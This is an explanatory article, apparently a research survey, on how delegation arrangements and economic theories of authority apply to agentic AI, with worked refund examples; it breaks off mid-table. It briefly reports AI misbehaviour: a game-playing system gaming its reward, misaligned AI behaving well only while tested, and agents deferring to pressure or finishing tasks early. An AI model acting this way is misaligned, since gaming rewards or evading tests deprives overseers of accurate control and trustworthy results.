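# How delegation arrangements shape the effectiveness of agentic AI systems

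## What a delegation arrangement is and what it is said to affect

An agentic AI system is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and taking actions. One example is a system that looks up a customer's order, checks the delivery record, decides whether the shop owes the customer money and sends the payment. A chatbot that only explains the shop's returns policy is not agentic. The model in an agentic system plans a step, takes it, reads the result and plans again. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this loop as the difference between an agent and a prompt or a fixed workflow.

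Using an AI agent is a form of delegation. The principal is the person or organisation that wants the task done, and the delegate is the human or AI that does it. A delegation arrangement is the assignment of tasks, authority, oversight and decision rights among people, institutions and AI agents. A decision right is the recognised power to make a given decision binding. Some researchers hold that the success of agentic systems depends more on these arrangements than on the quality of the model. Others expect better models to make most of the arrangements unnecessary.

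An online retailer might use an agent to handle refunds. Depending on the case, the agent may propose a refund to a staff member, execute it alone, or escalate the decision to someone with more authority.

### The parts of an arrangement

Suppose a customer asks a retailer's AI agent for a £340 refund on a coffee machine that arrived broken. Task scope determines whether the agent should handle the request. The retailer may have assigned it claims for damaged or missing goods, but not legal complaints. Permissions are the technical access that lets the agent act. For example, it may be able to read order histories and write to the payment system for sums up to £200. Scope and permissions can become mismatched by accident, since an engineer who grants full write access to payments expands what the agent can do even if its instructions stay the same.

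At £340 the case reaches an approval point, a step the agent cannot take until a person consents. MIT CISR, a research centre on information systems, drew on thirty executive interviews to propose that companies divide decisions between people and AI according to ambiguity and risk. How easily a mistake can be reversed also matters. A retailer can correct a wrong entry in a case file far more easily than it can recover money from a stranger's bank account.

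Review means checking the agent's work before or after it takes effect. A supervisor might read one in fifty of the refunds the agent paid without approval. Override means replacing the agent's decision with a binding one. A supervisor who can read the file but cannot stop the payment can review but not override. Escalation means the agent itself stops and passes the case to someone with more authority, for example because the photograph does not match the product or the customer mentions hardship. Accountability determines who answers to the customer and the auditor for the result. The retailer also needs a way to withdraw authority, such as lowering the £200 limit or temporarily letting the agent only propose refunds.

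*Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Holmström, 2026) discusses a very similar case, an agent that answers billing queries, and recommends that companies write these terms into a "delegation contract". This is an internal record, not a legal agreement, and managers must approve it again whenever the model, data or policy changes. Holmström's reason is that "capability is not authority". Good results on sorting claims do not settle whether the agent should move money, and a system that handles routine cases well may mishandle a closely related exception.

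Authority also differs from autonomy. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) uses authority for the decisions an agent may make and autonomy for how independently it makes them. In the paper's simulated supply chain, autonomy was only weakly linked to cost. It helped firms near the factory and hurt those near the customer. An older distinction separates formal authority, the official right to decide, from real authority, actual control over what happens. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) traces this distinction to the economists Aghion and Tirole. A supervisor who approves each proposed refund after a two-second glance has formal authority, but the agent has most of the real authority.

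Users also seem to see delegation as several separate questions. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) gave distinct answers about how much work an AI should do, how closely people should stay involved, how far the AI should lead, and who should have the final say.

### Accuracy, optimisation and effectiveness

Predictive accuracy is how often, or how closely, a model's judgments match the truth when someone tests the model alone. The retailer could test the refund agent's model by counting how many of a thousand old claims, which it already knows to be valid or invalid, the model classifies correctly. Optimisation quality is how close the system's chosen action comes to the best one under its stated objective. Effectiveness is how well the whole arrangement serves the principal, counting results, violations of limits, cost and delay.

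An agent can predict accurately and optimise well but still serve the retailer badly, sometimes because its objective is wrong. Suppose the retailer tells the agent to minimise repeat complaints. The agent predicts very well which customers will complain again after a refusal, and it pays exactly those customers, honest or not. Its choices are close to the best available under its instructions, but the retailer is now paying people for persistence. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) says that better prediction makes agents safer in many ordinary cases, but under a wrong objective it can help them find "cleaner shortcuts" or pick changes whose harms appear later.

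The trouble can also arise with a sound objective, because an accuracy score counts every error once while the retailer pays for errors in pounds. Some invented figures make this concrete. The retailer receives 10,000 claims a month, 9,500 of them averaging £40 and 500 averaging £1,500. Every model error is an unjustified payment, and for every five errors on small claims there is one on a large claim. A staff check costs £10, catches four bad payments in five and never blocks a good one. The monthly cost of bad payments and checks together is then:

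| Model accuracy | Agent pays every claim alone | Staff approve the 500 large claims | Staff approve every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% (300 errors) | £85,000 | £30,000 | £117,000 |
| 98.5% (150 errors) | £42,500 | £17,500 | £108,500 |
| 99.94% (6 errors) | £1,700 | £5,500 | £100,340 |

In the top row, the same model with the same accuracy score costs the retailer between £30,000 and £117,000, depending on the delegation arrangement. With half the errors, an agent that pays claims alone costs £42,500, still more than the weaker model with staff checking the large claims. In the bottom row, the checks cost more than they save. A check is worth having when *p* × *d* × *v* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the agent is wrong, *d* the share of errors that the checker catches, *v* the loss from an error and *c* the price of the check. For the large claims, the break-even error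 rate is about 0.83%. These calculations leave out delay and the possibility that fraudsters learn which claims go unchecked.

Buying the most capable system does not guarantee good results either. Rui Yang Teo, writing for the World Economic Forum, describes controlled tests of a system for supplier invoices in which the most capable and most expensive configuration performed worst. "Better" can also mean different things. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) distinguish a model that chooses better actions, a system that can reach more tools, and a system with more reliable authorisation, checking and recovery. The work they reviewed often documented improvements in choosing actions and reaching tools more directly than improvements in reliability.

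### A framework borrowed from human organisations

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind describe in detail what an arrangement should contain. They start from the observation that delegation is more than splitting up a task. A retailer could have one agent read the claim, another check the delivery record and another draft the reply. That division doesn't settle who may pay, who answers for a wrong payment, or why the paying agent should believe the checking agent. They define intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does what that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, makes roles, boundaries and intent clear, and establishes trust between the parties.

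Trust here means how strongly the delegator believes that the delegate can do the task within its stated limits and in line with the unstated intent behind it. Tomašev and colleagues want that belief to match the delegate's real capabilities. An agent with a good record would work under light supervision, while one with a poor record would face caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight.

On this account, an agent that delegates part of its task should pass on only the permissions that part needs, so the agent that checks delivery records cannot make payments. A delegator should keep dividing a task until it can verify each piece. Each delegator remains accountable for the work it hands on, so if the refund agent relies on an outside fraud-scoring service, it cannot blame the service for a bad payment. For small, routine tasks, the overhead of this whole process may exceed the task's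 value, and the delegator should then skip the process. The most effective choice, on the same account, balances speed, cost, accuracy and other aims, and need not be the most accurate one available.

The framework takes span of control from management research, where it means the number of workers one manager can supervise well. For the retailer, it is the number of agents, or of flagged refunds per hour, that one person can check before fatigue makes them miss errors. The framework also takes the authority gradient from aviation, where it means a gap in rank or experience so wide that it impedes communication. Juniors keep quiet about their doubts, and seniors give vague orders because they assume too much. A refund agent told to clear the backlog by tonight might pay doubtful claims when it should object, because models trained to follow instructions tend to agree.

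Tomašev and colleagues support their proposed framework with research on human managers, pilots and doctors. They report no trial of whether agents do better under the framework than without it. The research on people may not fully apply to AI agents, which do not tire and can be copied a thousand times overnight. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) draws on neighbouring traditions and warns against assuming that principles from human institutions will work for AI agents.

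### Arrangements against models

The weak form of the claim is that delegation arrangements affect results at a given model quality. Törnberg takes this position, arguing that what groups of agents achieve depends "not only on individual models" but also on the institutions that govern them. The top row of the refund table shows how easily this can be true.

The strongest version of the claim is that delegation arrangements matter more than model quality. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) leans towards this view. It calls for developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents, and argues that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to fill a role, much as a courtroom works whoever sits as judge. The analogy makes the claim look somewhat stronger than it is, since legal systems take some care over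 who may become a judge.

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, comes closest to quantifying the strong form of the claim. Across about 25,000 task runs with teams of AI agents, Dochkina attributes a 44% variation in quality to the rules agents use to coordinate and about 14% to the choice among strong models. However, the 44% is the gap between the best and worst of four sets of rules in a pilot with one small model. Elsewhere in the study, four models working in fixed team structures scored between 0.357 and 0.978 out of 1, a spread of 174%. Letting agents choose their own roles helped one strong model and hurt a weaker one, and Dochkina concludes that neither a good model nor good rules are enough alone.

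The strong form therefore has a measurement problem, because whether arrangements matter "more" than models depends on how bad an arrangement and how bad a model the comparison includes. In the refund table, the choice of arrangement for the 97% model is worth up to £87,000 a month, and the choice of model for the agent that pays claims on its own is worth up to £83,300. If the foolish option of checking every claim is excluded, the choice of arrangement is worth up to £55,000, which is less than the choice of model.

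Much of the opposing view comes from people who build agents. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), by Lance Martin, advises developers to "lean on the model, not the harness". The harness is the loop, tools, context handling and guardrails around a model. Martin argues that each piece of a harness encodes an assumption about what the model cannot do, and that these assumptions become outdated. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish tasks early as it neared the limit of the text it could process at once, so engineers added resets. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, and the resets became "dead weight". Martin also reports a web-research test in which models summarised their own progress as they went. With the same set-up, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% and Opus 4.6 scored 84%.

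*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) also argues on logical grounds that an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among others and combines their results, cannot increase what any single worker can do. If it just selects among their outputs, it can deliver only what at least one of them could have produced. For example, if none of five refund agents can read a Polish invoice, selecting among their outputs does not supply that ability. The argument is weaker when each worker solves a different part of the problem and the orchestrator joins the parts.

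The opposing view is strongest when applied to structure that makes up for a model's weaknesses, but the evidence there is mixed. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) calls it plausible that stronger models will increasingly build their own procedures, yet procedures written for one set of puzzle environments still helped OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In another Anthropic article, an engineer says that gains from prompts and harness design hit a ceiling, and that the next attempt split the work between an agent that generates and an agent that evaluates.

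A £200 payment limit is different because it restricts what the agent may do, not what it is able to do. Martin keeps this kind of structure and suggests that users confirm actions that are hard to reverse. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a control that becomes more necessary as models improve. Giving an agent a credential with narrow powers assumes that it cannot do much harm with them, and that assumption is weaker with more capable models. The engineers therefore put credentials where the model's code cannot reach them.

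Researchers can test the weak form by fixing the model and changing the rules. Törnberg proposes such an experiment, with matched populations of agents under different institutions. To choose between the strong form and the opposing view, researchers have to vary both models and arrangements, over the range a sensible buyer would consider. If the opposing view is right, the differences between arrangements should shrink as models improve. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a threshold of this kind for teamwork. If the strong form is right, the differences between arrangements should persist among the best models and be larger than the differences between those models.

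Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, varied both the structure and the model. They tested a single agent and seven team structures, each modelled on a historical government, with three models. On one benchmark, the success rates of the best and worst options differed by more than 57 percentage points for every model. Changing the model while keeping the structure fixed moved the success rate by between 21 and 75 points. A structure based on Tang-dynasty China was the best option for one model, at 88.2%, and the worst for another, at 27.2%. This reversal suggests that the effect of architecture depends partly on the model. Fei and colleagues rank architecture "on par with model capability", which is a weaker claim than the strong form.

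Task success is only part of effectiveness. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) scores business efficiency and ethics separately. Teams of agents did better than single agents on efficiency but worse on ethics. The difference depended a good deal on which model the researchers used and little on how they structured the team.

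## Economic theory: who should hold authority when interests and knowledge differ

The refund table in the previous section assumed that the agent makes the same number of errors whoever approves its payments. Economists who study organisations drop that assumption. In their models, how thoroughly people investigate a decision depends on whether they expect to make it, and they may hold back what they know. Transferring the right to decide can therefore change the result even when nobody becomes more capable. Most of this theory is about people in firms, and it applies to AI agents only where its assumptions hold.

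### Initiative and loss of control

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a principal and a delegate who must choose one project or none. Suppose a retailer's director and returns manager are considering several new returns policies. The policies all look alike at first, and some are bad enough that neither person would pick one without learning more about it.

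The director first decides who will hold formal authority. Both people then investigate, and the director learns how every policy would turn out with probability *E*, the manager with probability *e*. Anyone who doesn't learn this learns nothing. Raising either probability takes increasing effort. The person without formal authority then reports any findings, and the person with it decides. An informed decider picks their own favourite policy, while an uninformed one follows the other's suggestion, which is on average better than doing nothing.

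The director's favourite policy is worth *B* to the director, and the manager's favourite is worth *b* to the manager. Their interests partly overlap. The manager's favourite gives the director *αB* on average, and the director's favourite gives the manager *βb*. Aghion and Tirole call *α* and *β* congruence parameters. Both lie above 0 and go up to 1, where interests coincide. The expected payoffs are:

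| | Director keeps formal authority | Director delegates it |
|---|---|---|
| Director | *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − cost of *E* | *eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB* − cost of *E* |
| Manager | *Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − cost of *e* | *eb* + (1 − *e*)*Eβb* − cost of *e* |

Each person raises their effort until its marginal benefit equals its marginal cost. If the director keeps authority, the marginal benefit is (1 − *αe*)*B* for the director's effort *E* and (1 − *E*)*b* for the manager's effort *e*. The manager's findings are used only when the director has none, so the manager makes less effort when the director makes more. Under delegation the marginal benefits become (1 − *e*)*B* and (1 − *βE*)*b*. The manager investigates more because nobody can now overrule them, and the director investigates less. Delegation therefore gives the director more initiative from the manager, but the director loses control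 over the choice.

For a worked example, set both benefits to 1 and let effort cost its own square, so that marginal cost is twice the effort. With congruence of 0.5 for both, a director who keeps authority chooses *E* = (1 − 0.5*e*)/2 and the manager chooses *e* = (1 − *E*)/2. The solution is *E* = 0.429 and *e* = 0.286. The director's payoff is 0.429 + 0.571 × 0.286 × 0.5 − 0.184, or 0.327. The same steps give the other cases:

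| Congruence | Manager's effort, authority kept | Manager's effort, authority delegated | Director's payoff, authority kept | Director's payoff, authority delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.286 | 0.429 | **0.327** | 0.296 |
| 0.8 | 0.313 | 0.375 | 0.391 | **0.398** |

Aghion and Tirole assume that certainty is infinitely costly, which squared effort does not satisfy, but no effort here comes near 1.

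The best holder of authority changes between the rows, although both people's abilities and costs stay the same. The switch comes at a congruence of about 0.70. Wrongly delegating at a congruence of 0.5 lowers the director's payoff by 0.031, while delegation never raises it by more than about 0.008 in this example. Raising congruence from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the payoff by about 0.07 for a director who allocates authority well, so the other person's congruence with the director matters more here than who holds authority.

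A director who keeps formal authority but learns nothing will approve whatever the manager proposes, so the manager has the real authority. Aghion and Tirole show that urgency makes this more likely, because the director lacks time to investigate, and that a wide span of control has the same effect. They also find that a well-designed firm overloads its supervisors somewhat, because subordinates have a credible reason to investigate when their supervisor has no time to interfere.

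They also describe an intermediate arrangement, contingent delegation, in which the manager acts without approval but the director can later stop the project at a cost. The director does so only when the loss from letting it continue exceeds that cost. For the retailer's refund agent, a right to reverse payments gives the supervisor little control if reversing a payment costs more than the payment itself.

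This argument applies when the task is to find a good option. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with monitoring problems, such as embezzlement, where both sides know in advance which actions are wrong and more checking improves behaviour. Preventing refunds above the limit is a monitoring problem, while devising a better returns policy is mostly a problem of initiative.

### Bias against information

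Another group of models starts with a delegate who is already informed. The economist Bengt Holmström (not the Holmström who proposed delegation contracts for AI agents) founded this work in papers of 1977 and 1984. He studied a principal who commits to a set of permitted decisions and lets the delegate choose among them. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) uses a simple version in which the best decision for the principal is a number between 0 and 1 that only the delegate observes. The principal's loss is the square of the distance between that number and the actual decision. The delegate prefers a decision that is higher than the principal's best by a fixed amount, called the bias.

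In a hypothetical example, the right decision is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the principal's loss is the square of the gap between the decision made and the right one. An uninformed principal does best by choosing 0.5 and loses 1/12, or about 0.083, on average. If the principal instead gives a delegate full discretion, the average loss is the square of the delegate's bias plus the variance of its prediction errors, provided that those errors average zero and are unrelated to the right decision.

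| Who decides | Bias | Error variance | Principal's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed principal | none | none | 0.083 |
| More accurate delegate | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Less accurate delegate | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The less accurate delegate is the better choice. The more accurate one does worse than the principal's uninformed guess, and would do so even with perfect accuracy, because its bias alone causes a loss of 0.09.

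Limiting the delegate's discretion can make delegation worthwhile. If the delegate with a bias of 0.3 makes no errors but may not choose anything above 0.7, the principal's loss falls from 0.09 to 0.054, well below the loss from guessing. The limit matters only when the right decision is above 0.4. Below that, the delegate still makes full use of its knowledge. The retailer's £200 payment limit is a cap of this kind. Alonso and Matouschek find that when the bias is small, a threshold is the best arrangement for almost all common distributions.

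*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) applies the same reasoning to an AI whose bias is uncertain. Under a technical condition, the squared gap between the best cap and the highest possible state equals the average squared bias. On this analysis, the choice of delegation mechanism matters most when the AI is predictably biased or its bias is highly uncertain. This gives some support to the view that arrangements matter less as models improve, but only if the models become better aligned and not just more accurate.

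The principal could instead keep authority and ask the delegate for advice. The delegate then has a reason to exaggerate, so a sensible principal discounts its reports. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that delegating is better than asking as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the illustration, an error-free delegate with a bias of 0.1 can credibly report only whether the right decision is below or above 0.3. The principal's loss is 0.031 from asking and 0.01 from delegating. With a bias of 0.3, no advice is credible, and the principal should keep authority and guess.

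Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme, which counts against treating a human override as insurance with no downside. One reason, which Alonso and Matouschek point to, is that employees who expect their bosses to overrule them may act strategically, so the firm makes poorer use of what they know.

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, note that Dessein's result can fail when the delegate's bias depends on information that only the delegate has. In their laboratory experiment, managers chose among three projects and only workers knew which was best. Interests agreed in three situations and clashed in a fourth. Managers often kept authority and asked the workers for information. This worked better than the simplest equilibria predict, because workers mostly distorted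 the facts only when interests clashed. Managers who delegated imposed tighter restrictions when a clash was more likely, as the theory predicts.

*Informational control and organizational design* shows that Dessein's ranking reverses if the principal can limit the precision of the expert's information. This is unusual with a human expert but fairly common with an AI agent, because its operator decides which records it can read.

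### A person and an AI with different strengths

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to a principal who has both a human worker and an AI. The AI learns the values of all the projects with probability *E*, at no extra cost, and then recommends the principal's favourite. The worker learns these values with probability *e*, at a personal cost, and prefers a different project. The principal's payoff is *eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB* if the worker has authority and *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* if the AI has it.

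The worker exerts effort until its marginal cost equals (1 − *βE*)*b* when the worker has authority, or (1 − *E*)*b* when the AI does. Effort is therefore at least as high when the worker decides, and it falls as the AI becomes more reliable. Athey and colleagues warn of a person who "falls asleep at the wheel".

If *E* is at least as large as *α*, the AI should have authority. If *E* is smaller than *α*, the AI should have authority only if (1 − *E*)/(1 − *E*/*α*) is at least the ratio of the worker's effort under human authority to the worker's effort under AI authority. The table shows the principal's payoff for benefits of 1, *α* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.5, with costs of effort of *e*² and *e*²/2.

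| AI reliability *E* | Cost *e*²: worker decides | Cost *e*²: AI decides | Cost *e*²/2: worker decides | Cost *e*²/2: AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 0.400 | – | 0.800 | – |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.496 | 0.725 | 0.692 |
| 0.5 | 0.613 | 0.600 | 0.725 | 0.700 |
| 0.7 | 0.733 | 0.736 | 0.765 | 0.772 |
| 0.9 | 0.873 | 0.904 | 0.845 | 0.908 |

In both columns, the worker should hold authority until the AI's reliability reaches two-thirds, even though the AI has no interests of its own. When effort is very burdensome for the worker, every improvement in the AI helps the principal. When effort is less burdensome, a worker without an AI investigates thoroughly, and adding an AI of middling reliability discourages more effort than it replaces. The principal would then do better without an AI unless its reliability exceeds 0.75.

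Athey and colleagues show that a principal always prefers a more reliable AI if the worker's interests are far enough from the principal's or if the worker's effort responds only weakly to the AI's reliability. If neither condition holds, the principal may rationally limit investment in reliability. The principal may even prefer what they call an antagonistic AI, whose recommendations are biased against the worker's interests so that the worker tries harder to avoid needing them. These results apply only to imperfect AI, because a perfect AI would always receive authority. Across most of the range below perfect reliability in the table, reliability affects the payoff much more than the choice of who decides.

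Paying people to stay alert may not solve the problem. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) studies workers who can simply submit an AI's answer. It proves that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI improves. Effort changes the result only when the AI is wrong, so if the AI errs in one case in a hundred, the bonus for a correct answer has to be about ten times what it would be if the AI erred in one in ten.

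Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, considers a human who has private information and a known bias, such as a social worker who notices things a risk score misses but finds investigations burdensome. Delegating the decision to this person makes the principal strictly better off only if the person's information could lead them to choose either action, and the principal would make the same choice in each case if she saw that information. Otherwise, requiring a human in the loop can produce worse decisions than a system without one. These results are theoretical, and only experiments with people can establish how much effort an AI actually displaces.

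### Which assumptions fail for an AI delegate

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the case for giving up formal authority depends on effort being a burden to whoever makes it, and an AI agent has no evident equivalent of that burden. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that such an agent has no interests of its own, so incentive pay cannot motivate it and the principal must rely on monitoring and built-in constraints. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) assumes something similar, applying the usual incentive conditions to the client and the human wealth manager but treating the AI below them as carrying out a specification.

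If the delegate's effort does not depend on who has authority, the principal in this model does at least as well by keeping it. At any given levels of effort, the principal's payoff from keeping authority exceeds the payoff from delegating by *eE*(1 − *α*)*B*, which is never negative. In the example with congruence of 0.8, fixing the delegate's effort at 0.375 raises the payoff from keeping authority to about 0.42, against 0.40 from delegating. The principal can still approve proposals unread when checking is not worth the time. Overloading supervisors to encourage initiative would also serve no purpose.

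Whoever runs the agent can reintroduce effort costs. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), a supplier chooses which language model to use and how much computation to spend, while the client observes only the quality of the output. The supplier bears the cost but receives only part of the value, so it has a reason to economise. A retailer may face this problem if it rents its refund agent, but not if it chooses the model and sets the computing budget itself.

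An AI without personal interests can still be biased. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI's reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour in training, to an employment contract that cannot cover every situation. In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a system with points in a boat-racing game, and the system circled to collect points and never finished the race. An AI and its designer share a goal in principle, but any gap between the stated reward and the intended one recreates the conflict of interest that economists study. Holmström's bias term therefore applies to AI better than Aghion and Tirole's effort term does.

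Aghion and Tirole treat congruence as fixed, though they mention that recruitment and training might raise it. The owner of an AI model can retrain it and apply the change to every copy, but every copy also shares any bias that remains. Averaging many copies' answers can cancel independent errors, but in the earlier illustration it would only reduce the biased delegate's loss from 0.10 towards 0.09. Cheap copies also strain supervision. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal would take on unlimited subordinates if each cost nothing to add, because an unchecked project is still worth having on average. That conclusion is unsafe for agents whose unchecked actions can do serious harm.

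*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) notes that an artificial delegate may keep learning after it receives authority, so the shared interests that justified delegating to it may not last. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) calls it unrealistic to assume that a principal knows at the outset how far an AI's interests differ from the principal's. It proposes deciding case by case whether to delegate, weighing the system's alignment, accuracy and reach together.

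Testing can help a principal manage misaligned AI. *Friend or Foe* (2025) describes an earlier model in which the principal mixes real tasks with tests and the AI cannot remember past ones. With enough tests, misaligned systems either slip up or behave well to avoid detection, and the principal achieves the ideal result. An employer could hardly do this with a person. *Friend or Foe* instead limits the AI's information and discretion so that even an undetected misaligned system can do only bounded damage.

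### Who controls the menu

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal can investigate every project independently, but someone who uses an AI system for advice often sees only the options the system presents. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still sign off. The managers may study each option carefully without seeing the one they would have preferred.

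In the first example, suppose congruence is 0.5 and the director can approve or reject the manager's proposal but cannot find other policies. Investigation is then useless to the director, whose payoff falls from 0.327 to 0.25, below the 0.296 from openly delegating while still searching independently. At a congruence of 0.8, the restriction raises the director's payoff slightly, from 0.391 to 0.40, but only because the manager works harder. An AI delegate whose effort does not respond to authority would not make up for the director's lost ability to search in this way.

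Park is also concerned about the vendor. A company can change its prompts and workflows but not the values that a vendor trained into a commercial model, so it delegates to a system whose limits the vendor sets. Park calls this "stacked delegation". To measure those limits, Park gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta twenty business scenarios with two options each and tested whether a change of context could reverse their recommendations. A version of Meta's Llama with alignment training was much less able to change its recommendations than the version without it, and the leading commercial models were at least as rigid as the aligned Llama. The Llama comparison isolates the effect of training, but the evidence on commercial models is indirect. Some of this rigidity is desirable, since the same limits block harmful recommendations.

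Aghion and Tirole note that when some projects would cause a loss and the delegate can prove what it knows, even a principal without independent information can refuse approval until the delegate supplies evidence that rules those projects out. The retailer, for example, could require the agent to submit the delivery record and photograph with each proposed refund, in a form that staff can check against the original files.

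## Formal models of handing a decision from a person to a machine

In the economic models, delegation goes wrong because the delegate is biased or dislikes effort. It can also go wrong when both parties want the same result, because each knows things the other does not. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy et al., 2025) studies this second problem. In its model, a person looks at a case and either decides it herself or hands it to a machine, which then acts without anyone reviewing its choice.

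### What each party can see

In this model, a case is a list of *d* yes-or-no features, so there are *n* = 2^*d* possible cases. Case *x* occurs with probability *P*(*x*) and has a correct action *f*\*(*x*), which is a number, such as the amount to pay a customer. Taking action *a* instead causes a loss of (*a* − *f*\*(*x*))², so an error of £4 causes sixteen times the loss of an error of £1. The person and the machine see different subsets of the features, which may overlap.

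Cases that look the same to the person form a human category *C*, and cases that look the same to the machine form a machine category. Neither party can treat two cases in one of its own categories differently. The person's best action in a category is therefore the average of the correct actions there, and her expected loss ℓ_H(*C*) is their variance. The machine's designer chooses one action for each machine category in advance. The person knows her own average loss and the machine's, ℓ_M(*C*), in each human category, and hands over a category only if the machine's loss is lower. The two measures of performance are:

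- standalone loss = Σ *P*(*C*) × ℓ_M(*C*)
- team loss = Σ *P*(*C*) × min{ℓ_H(*C*), ℓ_M(*C*)}

Standalone loss is the machine's average loss if it decides every case. Team loss counts the machine's errors only in the categories the person hands over.

### An example with four cases

Suppose a shop gives customers a small credit when a delivery goes wrong. A staff member takes the phone call, so she knows whether the parcel was late or damaged. The machine reads only the courier's log, which may or may not show a fault. The four combinations are equally likely, and the correct credits are:

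| | Log shows no fault | Log shows a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Late parcel | £0 | £2 |
| Damaged parcel | £10 | £10 |

When the staff member decides alone, she pays £1 for every late parcel, which is always off by £1, and £10 for every damaged one, which is the correct amount. Her average loss is 0.5.

The machine that scores best on its own pays the average of each column, £5 or £6. In both rows it is wrong by £5 or £4, an average squared error of 20.5. The staff member does better in both rows, so she never uses it. A second machine pays £0 or £2, which is always right for late parcels but wrong by £10 or £8 for damaged ones. She delegates the late parcels to it and handles the damaged ones herself, so the team makes no errors.

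| Machine pays | Standalone loss | Cases handed over | Team loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 or £6 | 20.5 | none | 0.5 |
| £0 or £2 | 41 | late parcels | 0 |

The machine that is most accurate overall can therefore be the wrong delegate. A shop that compared the two machines on all four cases would buy the one its staff never use. Accuracy matters only on the cases the machine will decide, and the better delegate gets all of those right.

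The example also depends on the staff member having information that the machine lacks. A machine with access to both the complaint and the log would pay the right credit in all four cases and have the best score on both measures. In this model, whenever the machine has all the information the person has, the best standalone machine is also the best delegate.

Greenwood and colleagues show that when the best standalone machine differs from the best machine for the team, there is no upper limit on the loss from choosing the wrong one. Suppose the correct credits are £0 and £1 for late parcels and £0 and £100 for damaged ones. The best standalone machine pays £0 or £50.50. The staff member gives it the damaged parcels because she would do even worse with them, and the team's loss is about 613. With a machine that pays £0 or £100, the team's loss is 0.125. Raising the £100 credit increases the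 first loss without limit and leaves the second unchanged.

### Finding the best delegate

Greenwood and colleagues prove that the designer can find a best delegate by choosing a set *R* of human categories for the machine to handle. In each machine category, the machine then takes the average correct action over the cases in *R* and ignores all others. The best set minimises the sum of the person's loss outside *R* and the machine's loss inside it, and a person who follows her own interest will hand over the categories the designer chose. In the first example, the team's loss is 0.5 if the machine handles nothing, 0 if it handles only the late parcels, 0.5 if it handles only the damaged ones, and 20.5 if it handles both.

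With squared loss, both parts of this sum are variances. The person should keep categories in which the correct action hardly varies, as with damaged parcels. The machine should take categories that, when combined, leave little variation in the correct action among cases it cannot tell apart.

Searching through every set quickly becomes impractical. A person who sees five yes-or-no features has 32 categories, which allow about 4.3 billion sets. The paper proves that the general problem is NP-hard by showing that a fast solution would also solve a well-known hard problem about networks. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can find the best delegate for every task in a time that grows only as a power of *n*. This result concerns the worst case, and fast methods exist if the correct action is the sum of one part that depends on what the person sees and another that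 depends on what the machine sees, and the two vary independently. They also exist if either party sees only a few features that the other does not.

A company might instead release a general machine, observe where people use it, retrain it for those cases and repeat. This process always converges, but not necessarily on the best delegate. In the four-case example, it stalls immediately because nobody uses the first machine. Greenwood and colleagues simulated the process on random tasks in which each feature adds a fixed amount to the correct action. The process found the best delegate in 39% of tasks when each party saw one feature and in 52% when each saw six. With more features, it usually came close to the best result even when it didn't reach it.

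The designer may also have other goals, such as a supplier that earns money from each use and so wants people to hand over as much as possible. Suppose the correct credits are £10 and £11 for late parcels and £0 and £21 for damaged ones. A machine that pays £9.60 or £11.40 does slightly better than the staff member on both kinds of parcel, so she hands over everything and the team's loss is about 46. If the machine paid £0 or £21 instead, she would hand over only the damaged parcels and the team's loss would be 0.125.

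### When reported confidence decides who gets the task

The person in these examples knows how well the machine does in each category. In practice she may have only the machine's stated confidence, and Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, show that even honest confidence is not enough. They assume that both parties are calibrated, meaning that of all the claims a party rates as 90% likely to be valid, 90% are. The following invented set of fifteen claims meets that condition:

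| Number of claims | Person's estimate | Model's estimate | Valid claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 0 |
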